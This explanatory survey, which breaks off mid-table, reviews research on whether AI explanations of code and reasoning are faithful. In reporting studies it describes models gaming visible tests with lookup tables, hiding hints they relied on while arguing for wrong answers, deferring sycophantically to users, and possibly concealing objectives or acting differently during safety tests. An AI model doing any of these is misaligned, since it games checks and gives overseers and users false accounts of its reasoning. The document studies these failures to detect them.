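In an ordinary chain of thought, the answer does not have to follow from the reasoning. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example in which John has 13 Lego sets and sells some for $15 each. He then buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. Asked how many sets remain, the model works out that John must have had $200, then answers 0, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning. (He had $165, so he sold 11 sets and kept two.)

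Their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, divides the work into two stages:

1. A language model translates the question into a program, with comments in plain English.
2. A conventional interpreter runs the program, and the output is the answer.

For the question "Would a pear sink in water?", the model writes that a pear has a density of about 0.6 and water a density of 1. It adds the rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser, and the interpreter returns "No".

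The answer is guaranteed to follow from the program, because only running the program produces it. This guarantee does not cover why the model wrote that program. If the prompt hinted that the answer was 3, the model could write a program that returns 3 and never mention the hint. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage is still opaque. The guarantee also does not cover the English comments, because the interpreter ignores them. On three of four datasets, removing the comments from the prompt made little difference to accuracy, so a user who reads only the comments may learn little about what determined the answer.

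The original results are now mainly of historical interest. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, the method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 72.1% on school maths and from 40.8% to 58.9% on working out family relationships. It fell from 73.2% to 63.0% on general-knowledge questions, probably because Codex had seen little of the programming language used for them. Codex could not reliably carry out the programs it wrote, and accuracy on school maths dropped by 50.8 points when it had to state the answer itself after writing the program.

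A program can also compute the wrong thing. In a sample of 100 errors on school maths, 49 came from a badly chosen intermediate question, 24 from faulty code and 12 from misreading the problem. One problem compared losing 1.25 pounds a week with gaining 1.75 pounds a week over five weeks. The program did not give the two changes opposite signs, so it did not get the correct difference of 15 pounds. The program is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, and a user who reads it can find the mistake.

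Later work tries to catch such mistranslations automatically. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) has a solver check which of the possible answers each program allows. It discards programs that allow no answer, because they must contain a contradiction, and programs that allow several, because they are ambiguous. A program that misstates the problem but still allows exactly one answer passes this check. More broadly, Young points out that the approach does not extend to open-ended reasoning that cannot be translated into symbols.

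### Finding steps that the answer does not use

Running a program shows that it returns the answer, but not that the answer depends on every line. Suppose the question is how much money John had before buying the games. A model might write either of these programs:

| First program | Affects the output? | Second program | Affects the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `games = 8` | Yes | `games = 8` | No |
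| `price = 20` | Yes | `price = 20` | No |
| `left = 5` | Yes | `left = 5` | No |
| `total = games * price + left` | Yes | `total = games * price + left` | No |
| `answer = total` | Yes | `answer = 165` | Yes |

Both programs return the correct answer, 165, and in both cases the answer follows from the program. But the second program calculates the total and then never uses it. Its first four lines look like an explanation of the answer, although deleting them would not change what the program returns.

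Program slicing detects this. A slicing tool starts at the output and finds the lines that set the values the output uses, then the lines that those lines depend on, and so on. These lines form the slice, the part of the program that can affect the output. The first program's slice contains all five lines, and the second's contains only `answer = 165`. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) uses slicing for another purpose, to find which parts of a program are essential to a proof that the program is correct.

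A slice can include lines that don't affect the answer's value. If the last line were `answer = 165 + 0 * total`, all five lines would be in the slice because the last line uses `total`. A changed-input test detects this problem. If the number of games becomes 10, the answer should be 10 × 20 + 5 = 205. The first program returns 205, while the second program and the version with `0 * total` still return 165.

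The assessor should change each input separately, because a program could return 165 whenever there are eight games and do the calculation otherwise. It would pass the test with ten games, but it would still return 165 if the price rose to $30 for eight games, when the correct answer is 245. The assessor should also edit the values in the existing program before asking the model a new question, because a model asked about ten games could work out the total without the program and write `answer = 205`.

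Training can encourage models to write such programs if it rewards them for passing tests they can see. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* studies this with two Gemma 3 models trained to repair faulty code. A model can pass the visible tests without fixing the code by submitting a lookup table of the expected outputs. The study uses pattern matching to find these tables, then checks whether the model's reasoning also contained lookup code. If the reasoning contained none, it left out how the submitted code works.

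### Disagreement between reasoning and code

More often, a model reasons in ordinary language and then writes the code that a user asked for. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, examined 1,023 such cases from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were to write Python functions or add features to existing software. Reviewers judged whether the reasoning was correct, and automated tests judged the code:

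| | Code passed | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 185 | 56 |
| Faulty reasoning | 25 | 757 |

Zhang and colleagues report that 18.5% of the code was wrong despite correct reasoning, and that 11.9% of the correct code had faulty reasoning. The second figure matches their counts (25 of 210), but the first does not, since 56 of 241 is 23.2%. Correct reasoning led to failing code much more often for new features in existing software (44 of 59 cases) than for separate functions (12 of 182).

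These figures are only indirect evidence about faithfulness. Code can fail because the model ignored its plan or because it made a mistake while following it. Faulty reasoning can also be faithful. In one task, the model had to remove the path separator at the end of each string, but the instructions did not specify what to do with two in a row. The model removed both, but the tests required removing only one. The reviewers classed this as a problem with the reasoning, although the code was consistent with that reasoning. They also saw the test results while judging the reasoning, which may have made them more likely to find fault with it when the code had failed.

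Comparing the reasoning directly with the code avoids some of these problems. For cases where a model drafts secure code in its reasoning, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates proven bounds on the probability that the final code will also be secure. The final code was certified as risky for 22% of such drafts by one open-weight model and 49% by another, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed. The study used only ten prompts for this task, so the percentages may not hold more widely. *RFEval* (2026) also found that about 53% of inconsistencies in code generation occurred at the last step, between the explanation and the final code, compared with only 11% at the same step in mathematics.

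### Reasoning checked against execution traces

When a model explains what a program does, a computer can check the explanation against an execution trace, which records each line that ran and each change in a variable. In *Think Like You Execute*, Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use traces to produce training data at IBM. In one of their examples, a program searches the list [1, 3, 5, 4, 2] for a peak. In an ordinary explanation, a model writes that the program compares the item at position 2 with the one at position 1, but the trace shows that it compares position 2 with position 3.

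Their procedure has four steps:

1. Have a language model write five solutions and 25 tests for each problem, and run every solution on every test.
2. Group the solutions that pass the same tests, and score each group by its size times the number of tests passed. A group of four solutions that pass 18 tests scores 72. Keep a solution from the highest-scoring group.
3. Run that solution, record the trace, and have a language model describe the trace in words.
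4. Extract the variable names, values and control-flow terms from each sentence of the description, and look for them in the nearby part of the trace. Discard the description if any are missing, or if its input or output is wrong.

The checks rejected about 30% of the descriptions, and 54,000 examples remained after duplicates were removed. Thakur and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on 25,000 problems and tested how well it predicted the results of running code:

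| Training data | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Questions and answers without reasoning | 52.7% |
| Reasoning chosen by a language model that saw no traces | 59.3% |
| Reasoning from traces, with one solution and one test per problem | 62.1% |
| Full procedure | 68.2% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that grounding the reasoning in execution matters most. The table supports this less strongly than the gap between 59.3% and 68.2% suggests, because traces with a single solution and test reached only 62.1%. Much of the benefit seems to depend on having reliable code to trace.

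The checks show that a description matches the program's execution, but not how the trained model reaches its own predictions, since it predicts the output without running the program. It could guess the output and then write a description that happens to match the trace. Thakur and colleagues tested whether the trained model's answers were more often correct when its reasoning was internally consistent. The AUC was 0.567, compared with 0.502 for the original model, where 0.5 is chance. Training on accurate descriptions clearly improved the model's predictions, but this is very weak evidence that its reasoning became more faithful.

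### Counterfactual edits to programs

Companies also use models to evaluate code, for example to predict whether a change will slow a program down. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) explains such predictions at Facebook by finding a small edit that reverses them. In one example, a developer has replaced an optimised function, `genStoreHandle`, with a general one, `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` reverses the prediction. The developer learns that this function call mattered and can ignore the rest of the change.

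The search hides one token of the code, uses a language model to generate plausible replacements, and runs the classifier on each edited version. If none reverses the prediction, it replaces a second token in the most promising candidate, and so on. Plausible replacements reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs that affects removal tests. When the search renames a variable, it changes every occurrence so that the code still makes sense.

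Cito and colleagues set three conditions for an explanation: the prediction must change, the edited code must look natural, and the correct answer must change too. The third condition distinguishes an explanation from an adversarial example, an edit that causes a wrong prediction. But it is a poor requirement for faithfulness. If renaming a variable reverses a prediction about speed, the correct answer stays the same, yet the edit shows that the model's prediction depends on the name. The search cannot enforce this condition anyway, because it has no access to the correct answers. Cito and colleagues note that an edit that makes no sense to the user is a strong hint that the prediction is wrong.

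Every explanation is true in a narrow sense, because the search has confirmed that the edit reverses the prediction. This does not rule out other edits that would do the same. In a small study, three Facebook employees found 25 of 30 explanations useful and correctly judged whether the model was right in 26 cases. The explanations overlapped with experts' reasons in 10 of 11 cases, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

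### Separating causes from correlations

Counterfactual edits explain one prediction at a time. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, ask what affects a model's performance across a whole dataset. For example, if a model predicts the next token less accurately in buggy code, the bugs may be the cause, or buggy code may simply be longer. Their method, do_code, has four steps:

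1. Draw a diagram of the assumed causes, including confounders, which affect both the suspected cause and the outcome.
2. Use the diagram to work out which confounders to adjust for.
3. Estimate the effect after adjustment.
4. Test the estimate, for instance by replacing the suspected cause with random values, which should reduce the effect to about zero.

In its simplest form, the adjusted effect of bugs is

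effect = Σ (average error on buggy code of length *z* − average error on fixed code of length *z*) × (share of code with length *z*)

Suppose a model's average error is 4 on long functions and 2 on short ones, whether or not they have bugs. If 80% of the buggy functions are long but only 20% of the fixed ones are, the average error is 3.6 on buggy code and 2.4 on fixed code. This difference of 1.2 comes entirely from function length, so the effect of bugs after adjusting for length is zero.

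Palacio and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small GPT-2 model. The association between bugs and error was 0.67, while the estimated causal effect was −0.0002 after adjusting for code length. The first number is a distance between distributions and the second is a difference in averages, so the size of the drop means little. The near-zero effect is more informative, but it is reliable only if the causal diagram includes every important confounder. It is also an average, so it could hide bugs that matter in particular programs.

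### Wrong reasons and unfaithful reports

Models that detect security flaws often highlight the lines behind their prediction. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that opens a file without checking whether the file's name leads to a different file. The detector LineVul correctly labelled the function vulnerable with nearly 100% confidence. However, its attention weights gave only 8% of the credit to the line that opens the file, and 45% to two lines on a separate branch that could not affect it.

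UntrustVul identifies such cases without knowing where the flaw is. It first compares each highlighted line with vulnerable lines from past software. If a line does not resemble any of them, UntrustVul traces its data dependencies (which lines use the values it sets) and its control dependencies (which lines it allows to run). It treats the line as irrelevant if no dependency leads from it to a line that might be vulnerable. UntrustVul gives a low trust score to predictions that rely mainly on irrelevant lines.

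UntrustVul identified untrustworthy predictions among 115,000 made by four detectors, with an F1 score of 82% to 94%. The F1 score overstates its performance because most of the predictions were untrustworthy. The AUC, which does not depend on how common untrustworthy predictions are, was 70% to 88%.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues state that they assess whether the highlighted reasons are reasonable, not whether the highlighting is faithful. If a detector highlights an irrelevant line, it may have relied on that line, or the explanation may be wrong. The two faults can occur separately:

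| What the detector relied on | What the explanation highlights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe line | The unsafe line | Good reason, faithful report |
| A variable name | The variable name | Bad reason, faithful report |
| A variable name | The unsafe line | Bad reason, unfaithful report |
| The unsafe line | A variable name | Good reason, unfaithful report |

UntrustVul would accept the third case, in which a plausible explanation hides a defect in the detector.

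The same ambiguity affects *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) measure the overlap between highlighted lines and vulnerable ones, and conclude that irrelevant lines consistently influence detectors. Their use of three explainers, including attention and integrated gradients, makes this conclusion more credible than if they had used one, but all three could misidentify what the detector used.

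Editing the code can separate the two faults. An assessor can repair the unsafe line and keep the variable name, then restore the line and rename the variable throughout. If the detector still reports a flaw after the repair but not after the renaming, it relied on the name, even if the explanation highlights something else. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions in this way, so its evidence does not depend on an explainer. Models trained without written reasoning raised many false alarms on repaired code, which suggests they had learned surface patterns instead of the causes of the flaws.

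An explanation that describes the code accurately may still not report how a model reached its verdict. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of GPT-5.4's explanations of 30 functions as fully correct, which shows only that GPT-5.4 can describe code well. Checking that an explanation agrees with the verdict is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. *X-LocVul* (2026) includes such a check and cautions that the check can detect a contradiction but cannot show that either the explanation or the label is correct.

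### Correct claims beside unrelated prose

Explanations of code can also combine claims that a program can check with prose that it cannot. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tested whether tying a model's activations to the checkable claims would make the prose faithful as well. Their models produce an explanation followed by a short claim, such as "this proof is valid". An outside program, the verifier, supplies the correct label. During training, a linear classifier tries to predict that label from the average activations over the explanation, and its errors are added to the usual training loss:

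loss = (error in predicting text) + *λ*₁ × (error in the claim) + *λ*₂ × (error of the classifier)

The last term rewards the model for making the label readable from its activations. Ananthula and Kumarappan then apply a sequence of increasingly demanding tests:

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? | The model can produce the right label | The explanation may have been added afterward |
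| Can the classifier read the label? | The activations contain the information | The model may not use it |
| Does the classifier follow a swapped explanation? | It reads that passage | It may recognise stock phrases |
| Does patching the explanation's activations change the claim? | The activations affect the claim | The result needs comparison with suitable controls |
| Is the generated explanation correct? | The prose matches the code or proof | The prose may not describe the model's computation |

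They also ran controls with random labels and with activations from the wrong passage. In an artificial task with eight possible states, patching the explanation's activations after the first of two layers changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the classifier. Patching after the second layer had no effect because there was no later layer to use the change.

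The next setting used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained GPT-2 on 1,000 short proofs with explanations of why each succeeds or fails. The classifier predicted Lean's verdict with 100% accuracy, compared with about 50% without the extra loss. They then paired valid proofs with explanations of failure, and invalid proofs with explanations of success. Each classifier's predictions always matched the input it was given, whether that was the explanation or the proof.

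This shows that each classifier uses the passage assigned to it, but not that the model assessed the proof, since the explanation alone was enough to determine the first classifier's verdict. The model's own claims were also less reliable than the classifier. When training made the verdict readable only from the explanation, the classifier scored 100%, but the model stated the right verdict 64% of the time.

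In the third setting, a four-layer model processed positions from the board game Go, together with commentary. The classifier predicted which of ten ranges contained Black's chance of winning, as estimated by the Go program KataGo. It was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% when trained without the extra loss. When the researchers swapped the commentary, its predictions matched the new commentary in 52% to 55% of cases and the original position in about 14%. But the commentary came from templates that drew partly on KataGo's estimates, so the text already contained clues to the label.

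A classifier can be highly accurate while relying on the wrong part of its input. On a fact-checking task, a GPT-2 classifier was right about 44% of the time when it read only the evidence, and about 84% of the time when it also read the statement being checked. The version that read both responded less to changes in the evidence, which suggests that it relied partly on the statement's wording.

In the code setting, the models made 12 claims about each function, including its running time, the kind of algorithm and whether it changes its input. The classifiers read these claims from the activations with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the extra loss. For a function that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest item, the model's claims about running time and memory use were correct, but in prose it wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and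 gave the wrong running time. It also explained a function that tests for prime numbers as a binary search. In a manual review, none of 20 explanations described what the code does.

Ananthula and Kumarappan repeated the experiment with GPT-2, both with and without its original training on general text, and got the same mismatch. Raising the weight on the classifier's error from 1 to 10,000 did not help either, because that error shapes the activations but does not reward the model for writing a correct sentence.

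One version tried to make the claims depend on the explanation by letting them receive information only from the positions where the model wrote it. The classifiers still read the claims perfectly, but again none of the 20 reviewed explanations was correct. The activations at those positions carry information from the code, whatever words the model writes there. Routing every claim through the explanation's activations therefore does not guarantee that the claim follows from the explanation's text.

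This result may not apply to ordinary models because the training data deliberately paired each function with an explanation of a different one. The models had learned to write unrelated prose, so the experiment cannot show how often a model trained on matching explanations would do so. It does show that a model can give a false explanation even when readings from its activations are nearly perfect. The models were also very small. Some had two to four layers, and the largest, GPT-2, had 124 million weights, less than 2% as many as Steerling-8B.

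## Training language models to explain themselves faithfully

Ordinary training does not reward a language model for describing how it computed its answers, so researchers have looked for a reward that does.

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reported limited success in early attempts to make models' reasoning more faithful. Following the idea behind early answering, it treated reasoning as more likely to be faithful if the model's answer moved toward its final answer as the model read more of the steps.

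### Rewarding only the answer

Reasoning models seemed to offer an easier route to faithful explanations. Their training often rewards correct final answers, and a model that needs its written reasoning to reach those answers might also report more of what influenced them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues in their prompts significantly more often than non-reasoning models did. The paper suggested that rule-based rewards caused the difference, but this remained a hypothesis because the training of some of the models was undocumented.

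Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea by training an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding only outcomes. Anthropic reports that the model at first more often mentioned the hints it used, with relative increases of 63% and 41% on two sets of questions. The rate then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on one set and 20% on the other. The levelling off is more informative than the percentages, which depend on the wording of the hints and on the judge, as Young found for DeepSeek-R1.

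In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. When a reward depends only on the answer, the model gets the same reward whether it mentions the hint or invents a justification.

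### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses simulatability as the reward. Reasoning scores well if it helps another language model, the simulator, predict what the model would do on a changed input. The main version of the training has six steps:

1. Insert a cue, such as the user's opinion, into each of 1,000 questions with two possible answers. The counterfactual input is the same question without the cue.
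2. Have the model answer both versions, with written reasoning.
3. Have the simulator predict the answer to the version without the cue. It makes one prediction from the original question and answer alone, and another with the reasoning as well.
4. If the prediction made with the reasoning is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to report the cue's role openly. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
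5. Train the model to make the reasoning that led to correct predictions more probable and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less probable.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the newly trained model, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents errors in the arithmetic, the quantity to minimise in step 5 is

loss = −*R* × log *p*(good reasoning and its answer) − 0.4 × *R* × log[1 − *p*(bad reasoning and its answer)]

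The weight *R* is 5 if the reasoning changed whether the simulator predicted correctly, and smaller otherwise.

In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers no, but it answers yes when her remark is removed. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion in its reasoning but did not give it as a reason for the answer, which it justified by calling the offence minor. After training, it wrote that most people would find the act unacceptable, and then "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The table shows how the simulator's predictions would score, depending on what the model answers without the remark.

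| Explanation for answering no | Prediction without the remark | Score if the model answers yes | Score if the model answers no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offence is minor | No | 0 | 1 |
| The model is deferring to the user | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The model did answer yes, so the second explanation gets the point. If the remark had made no difference, the first explanation would have got it. The reward therefore favours crediting a cue only when the cue changed the answer, and it does not penalise the model for deferring.

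For example, suppose *R* is 5 and the model gives the good reasoning a probability of 0.2 and the bad reasoning 0.5. (Real probabilities of whole texts are far smaller.) The loss is −5 × log 0.2 − 2 × log 0.5 = 9.4. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to −5 × log 0.5 − 2 × log 0.8 = 3.9.

### Results of simulation training

Hase and Potts measured how well the simulator could detect that a cue had changed an answer. Their score is

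G-mean = √[(share of influenced answers detected) × (1 − share of false alarms)]

A simulator that detects 80% of influenced answers with 5% false alarms scores √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterward, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator's predictions without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the explanations.

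Instructions alone helped much less than training. When the researchers described the test to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, its G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 after training. The training also worked for cues and datasets it had not included. Training a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general exam questions raised its score on medical exam questions from 0.25 to 0.72.

The results were much weaker when the changed input was a different but related question, such as one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, it rose by a similar amount without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its explanations had not become more useful. There was no improvement on general exam questions.

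Cues against an answer, such as a comment calling an option incorrect, were also difficult. Qwen learned to report these cues on the training questions, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour of an answer, the score rose from 34% to 72%.

In another experiment, the researchers put the cue only in the changed question, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it had not seen and could only guess which cue to discuss. The training therefore seems to teach models to report certain visible influences, which is useful for monitoring but much narrower than a general ability to explain their answers.

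### Preference training on a faithfulness test

Simulation training needs a changed input for every question. FaithMATE, the method that Sun and colleagues used to compare faithfulness tests, instead trains on scores from tests that alter the reasoning or make the model forget a step:

1. Have the model write several chains of thought for each question.
2. Score each one on a chosen test.
3. Pair the highest-scoring chain with the lowest-scoring one.
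4. Train the model either to imitate the better chain or to prefer it to the worse one.

Suppose the test replaces the reasoning with dots, and the probability of the model's answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60 for one chain of reasoning and from 0.90 to 0.85 for another. Each chain's score is the drop in probability, so the first scores 0.30, the second scores 0.05, and the first becomes the preferred example. Training on preferences raised scores by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.013 for imitation.

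Training on one kind of test often improved scores on the other. Training on a test that edits the text improved the score on the forgetting test in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the forgetting test improved scores on the text-editing tests in 47 of 55.

But some tests conflict. When Sun and colleagues trained models to respond to inserted mistakes, the models' scores on the paraphrasing test fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the mistake test if it changes its answer when the reasoning changes, so it can improve by becoming sensitive to every edit. That would lower its score on the paraphrasing test, where it should keep its answer when only the wording changes.

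Merging separately trained models produced larger gains but did not remove this conflict. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging a model trained on early answering with one trained on the dots test raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38. The merged model's paraphrasing score, which is ideally zero, worsened from −0.022 to −0.040.

It is also unclear whether higher scores meant more faithful explanations. In one example, the question is how to improve one's health, and the prompt states that rest is good for health. Before training, a Qwen model chose "a spa trip" but wrote that spas might not directly improve health. After training, it cited the fact about rest and concluded that the spa trip fitted best. The new argument supports the answer better, but the old mismatch may have been a useful sign that the model had reached its answer in some other way, which a neater argument would hide.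 Sun and colleagues claim only that training shows how far their tests agree with each other, not that the tests are valid measures of faithfulness.

### Training on experiments inside the model

A more direct reward comes from interpretability experiments, whose results provide an answer key. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

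- What kinds of text activate this internal feature?
- How would the output change if these activations came from another run?
- How would the answer change without this part of the prompt?

The second kind asks for the result of activation patching. If patching from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" changes the output to "Italy", the explainer should report that change. Training minimises

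loss = −average of log *p*(correct report | question)

The researchers trained only the explainer and kept the target model fixed. They compared a trained copy of the target, Qwen3-8B, with an untrained copy and with a trained Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each explainer gave exactly the right report.

| Experiment | Trained copy of the target | Different trained model | Untrained copy |
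|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. Their evidence fits a weaker claim at least as well, that a model explains a target better when its activations resemble the target's. When describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and a Qwen model scored 70.3. In the hint experiment, a copy could also have worked out how it would answer the question without the hint, which doesn't require knowing how the hint acted inside the network.

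This kind of access is still valuable because experiments take a lot of resources. The Llama copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the feature descriptions with 0.8% of the training data. But Li and colleagues advise checking a model's reports about itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Li points out in *Introspective Interpretability* that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour. The answers used to check its explanations would then be out of date, and researchers would have to repeat the experiments that produced them. Many questions are also too easy to test introspection. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a correct report there is no evidence that the model introspected.

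### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders need no answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2026 to translate a model's activations into ordinary English. The method uses two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations *h* and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations as a new list, *ĥ*. The closer the match, the larger the verbaliser's reward:

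reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead states the aim as minimising 1 − cos(*ĥ*, *h*), which depends only on the angle between them.

This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a code that reproduces the activations perfectly but that people can't understand. The developers therefore first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text that precedes each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries.

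Their main score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If the errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as Russian. The researchers then found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in the training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal things that a model cannot or will not state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

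### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objected that the reward measures whether a description identifies the activations, not whether it explains what they do. For example, a description might say that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half, in which case deleting the second half would not change the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the score much either.

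The developers' measurements partly support this objection. Removing true claims about the input text from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was noisy. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. These measurements did not cover claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones in dispute.

The original research already contains a partial reply. The researchers treat descriptions as hypotheses, look for recurring themes and check their findings by other methods. In one case, according to the description, Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This intervention is good evidence that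 the described state influences the choice of rhyme, and it doesn't rely on the reconstruction score.

The objectors answer that such checks are missing where people most need them, for example when a model may be hiding an objective. This is an overstatement, because they also propose using the rabbit-and-mouse method to check any claim about what a state does. If editing a description changes the model's behaviour as the claim predicts, that supports the claim even when there is no known correct answer to compare it with. The result can still fit several interpretations. For example, a state that affects behaviour during safety tests might represent the belief "this is a test", or only the artificial style of the prompt.

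### Higher scores without more faithful explanations

All of these rewards are proxies for faithfulness, and training can increase them without making explanations more faithful. In simulation training, a model can score better by giving more predictable answers. It can also score better by following cues more often and reporting this, because the largest weights go mostly to cases in which a cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

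Each reward also covers only part of what a faithful explanation needs. Under the criteria that Barez and colleagues set out, training on cues mainly rewards completeness, while training on corrupted reasoning rewards causal relevance, so a model could improve on one and still fail the other. Penalising what reasoning text says can also make the text less informative while the behaviour continues.

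### Training for self-consistency

*Position*, published in August 2026, argues that the underlying problem is that developers usually train models on one response at a time. A model that defers to users may give a sensible-looking answer in every conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares its answers. The proposal is to reward consistency between responses:

objective = (usual training objective) + *λ* × (average of *φ*)

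In the simplest case, *φ* is 0 if two responses are consistent and −1 if they are not, and *λ* sets how much consistency matters. When this method is used to train faithful explanations, one response is the model's account of its behaviour and the other is its behaviour on a changed input. Developers only have to judge whether the account matches what the model does, which is often easier than writing a correct account themselves, and they need no record of the model's true reasoning.

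However, a model can make the two match by changing either one. Suppose it claims to ignore users' opinions but follows them. It could admit this or stop doing it, and either change would bring *φ* to 0. A model that answered "no" to everything and said so would also be perfectly consistent. *Position* acknowledges such degenerate solutions and recommends also training for helpfulness. It accepts that consistency does not guarantee honesty, and cites experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

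A model's explanation can be consistent but false. If two factors are correlated and the model attributes its output to the wrong one, it will not contradict itself until an example varies one factor without the other. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the developer includes.

The broader hope behind the proposal is that training models on some kinds of consistency will make them consistent in general, as training on some instructions teaches them to follow others. Results so far give this limited support. Simulation training carried over to new cues and new subjects, but Hase and Potts found no transfer between reporting cues and explaining answers to related questions. Li lists transfer between different kinds of self-explanation as an open problem.

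## Checking the tests and reporting the result

A faithfulness test can give good scores to false explanations or bad scores to true ones. To check a test, researchers apply it to a model whose process they already know. They score one explanation that describes the process accurately and one that doesn't, and see whether the first gets the better score.

### Cases with a known answer

One way to get such a model is to plant a rule in the training data, as in the photographs where every wolf stood in snow. This makes the rule useful but doesn't guarantee that the model learned it and nothing else. Another way is to compile a short program into a network's weights, which makes the program the correct explanation. Compiled networks are small and don't write prose, so researchers can use them to check attributions and claims about activations, but not self-explanations.

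*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trains small transformers on short arithmetic chains with varying amounts of noise in the reasoning steps. With little noise, the models' chains were consistent, and altering the reasoning changed the answer. Beyond a certain level of noise, the chains became less consistent, and altering them barely affected the answer. Both measures, consistency and the effect of altering the reasoning, changed as the training data would suggest, which is some evidence that they are valid. The study falls just short of planting a known reasoning process in the models, because the researchers controlled only the data, not the computation that the models learned.

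### Edited models

A third approach is to edit a fact in an existing model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit two copies of a model so that they give the same answer for different reasons. Asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy should answer no because it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The score for a test is

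diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) ÷ (pairs tested)

Random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B. The first four tests alter the reasoning text, and the fifth, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation.

| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
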